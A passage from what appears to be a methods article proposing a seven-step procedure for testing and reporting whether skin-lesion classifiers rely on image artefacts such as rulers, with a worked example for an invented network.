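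The harm an artefact does depends on how many diagnoses it changes, in which direction, and how often it appears in the clinic, so showing that a classifier relies on the artefact is not enough to establish how much harm it does.

### A reporting procedure

Nicolson and colleagues reviewed studies that used concept vectors in medical imaging and computer vision, and found that almost none had checked whether the vectors disagreed between layers, were entangled with other concepts or depended on position in the image. A report of a concept test should include these checks, along with controls and a direct measure of the effect on diagnoses.

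1. **Set the terms in advance.** Name the artefact, including its size or design, and the layers to test. Ask dermatologists for the largest acceptable share of changed diagnoses, separately for melanomas and benign lesions.
2. **Check the vectors.** Report their accuracy on held-back images, their spatial norms and their similarity to vectors for related artefacts. Compare a linear classifier with a non-linear one.
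3. **Run positive controls.** Train networks that rely on the artefact to the smallest degree that would matter, confirm this by adding the artefact to images, and report how many of them the test detects.
4. **Run negative controls.** Train networks on images in which the artefact is equally common beside melanomas and benign lesions. Confirm that adding it does not change their diagnoses, and report how many the test wrongly flags. Randomised networks can show whether a score depends on training.
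5. **Test several layers.** Leave out any layer with no non-linearity after it. Correct for the number of tests, and publish every score, including the non-significant ones.
6. **Report effect sizes.** Give the average score with its confidence interval, the spread between vectors and the average slope. Show the variation between images separately, because it does not measure uncertainty about the vector. Adebayo and colleagues advise testing an artefact against the class it is linked to. If the link is unknown, compute the slopes of the melanoma output on both melanomas and benign lesions.
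7. **Follow up with an intervention.** Add and remove the artefact in realistic ways, whatever the concept test found. Count changes towards and away from melanoma separately, and give an upper limit for each.

A report on an invented network might read: "Ruler scores were not significant at any of four layers. The same test detected 12 of 20 control networks in which rulers changed about 5% of diagnoses, and wrongly flagged 2 of 20 in which rulers changed none. Adding realistic rulers to images of 300 benign lesions and 300 melanomas changed the diagnosis of two benign lesions and no melanomas. For the ruler designs we tested, the upper limits are about 2% for new false alarms and 1% for newly missed melanomas."
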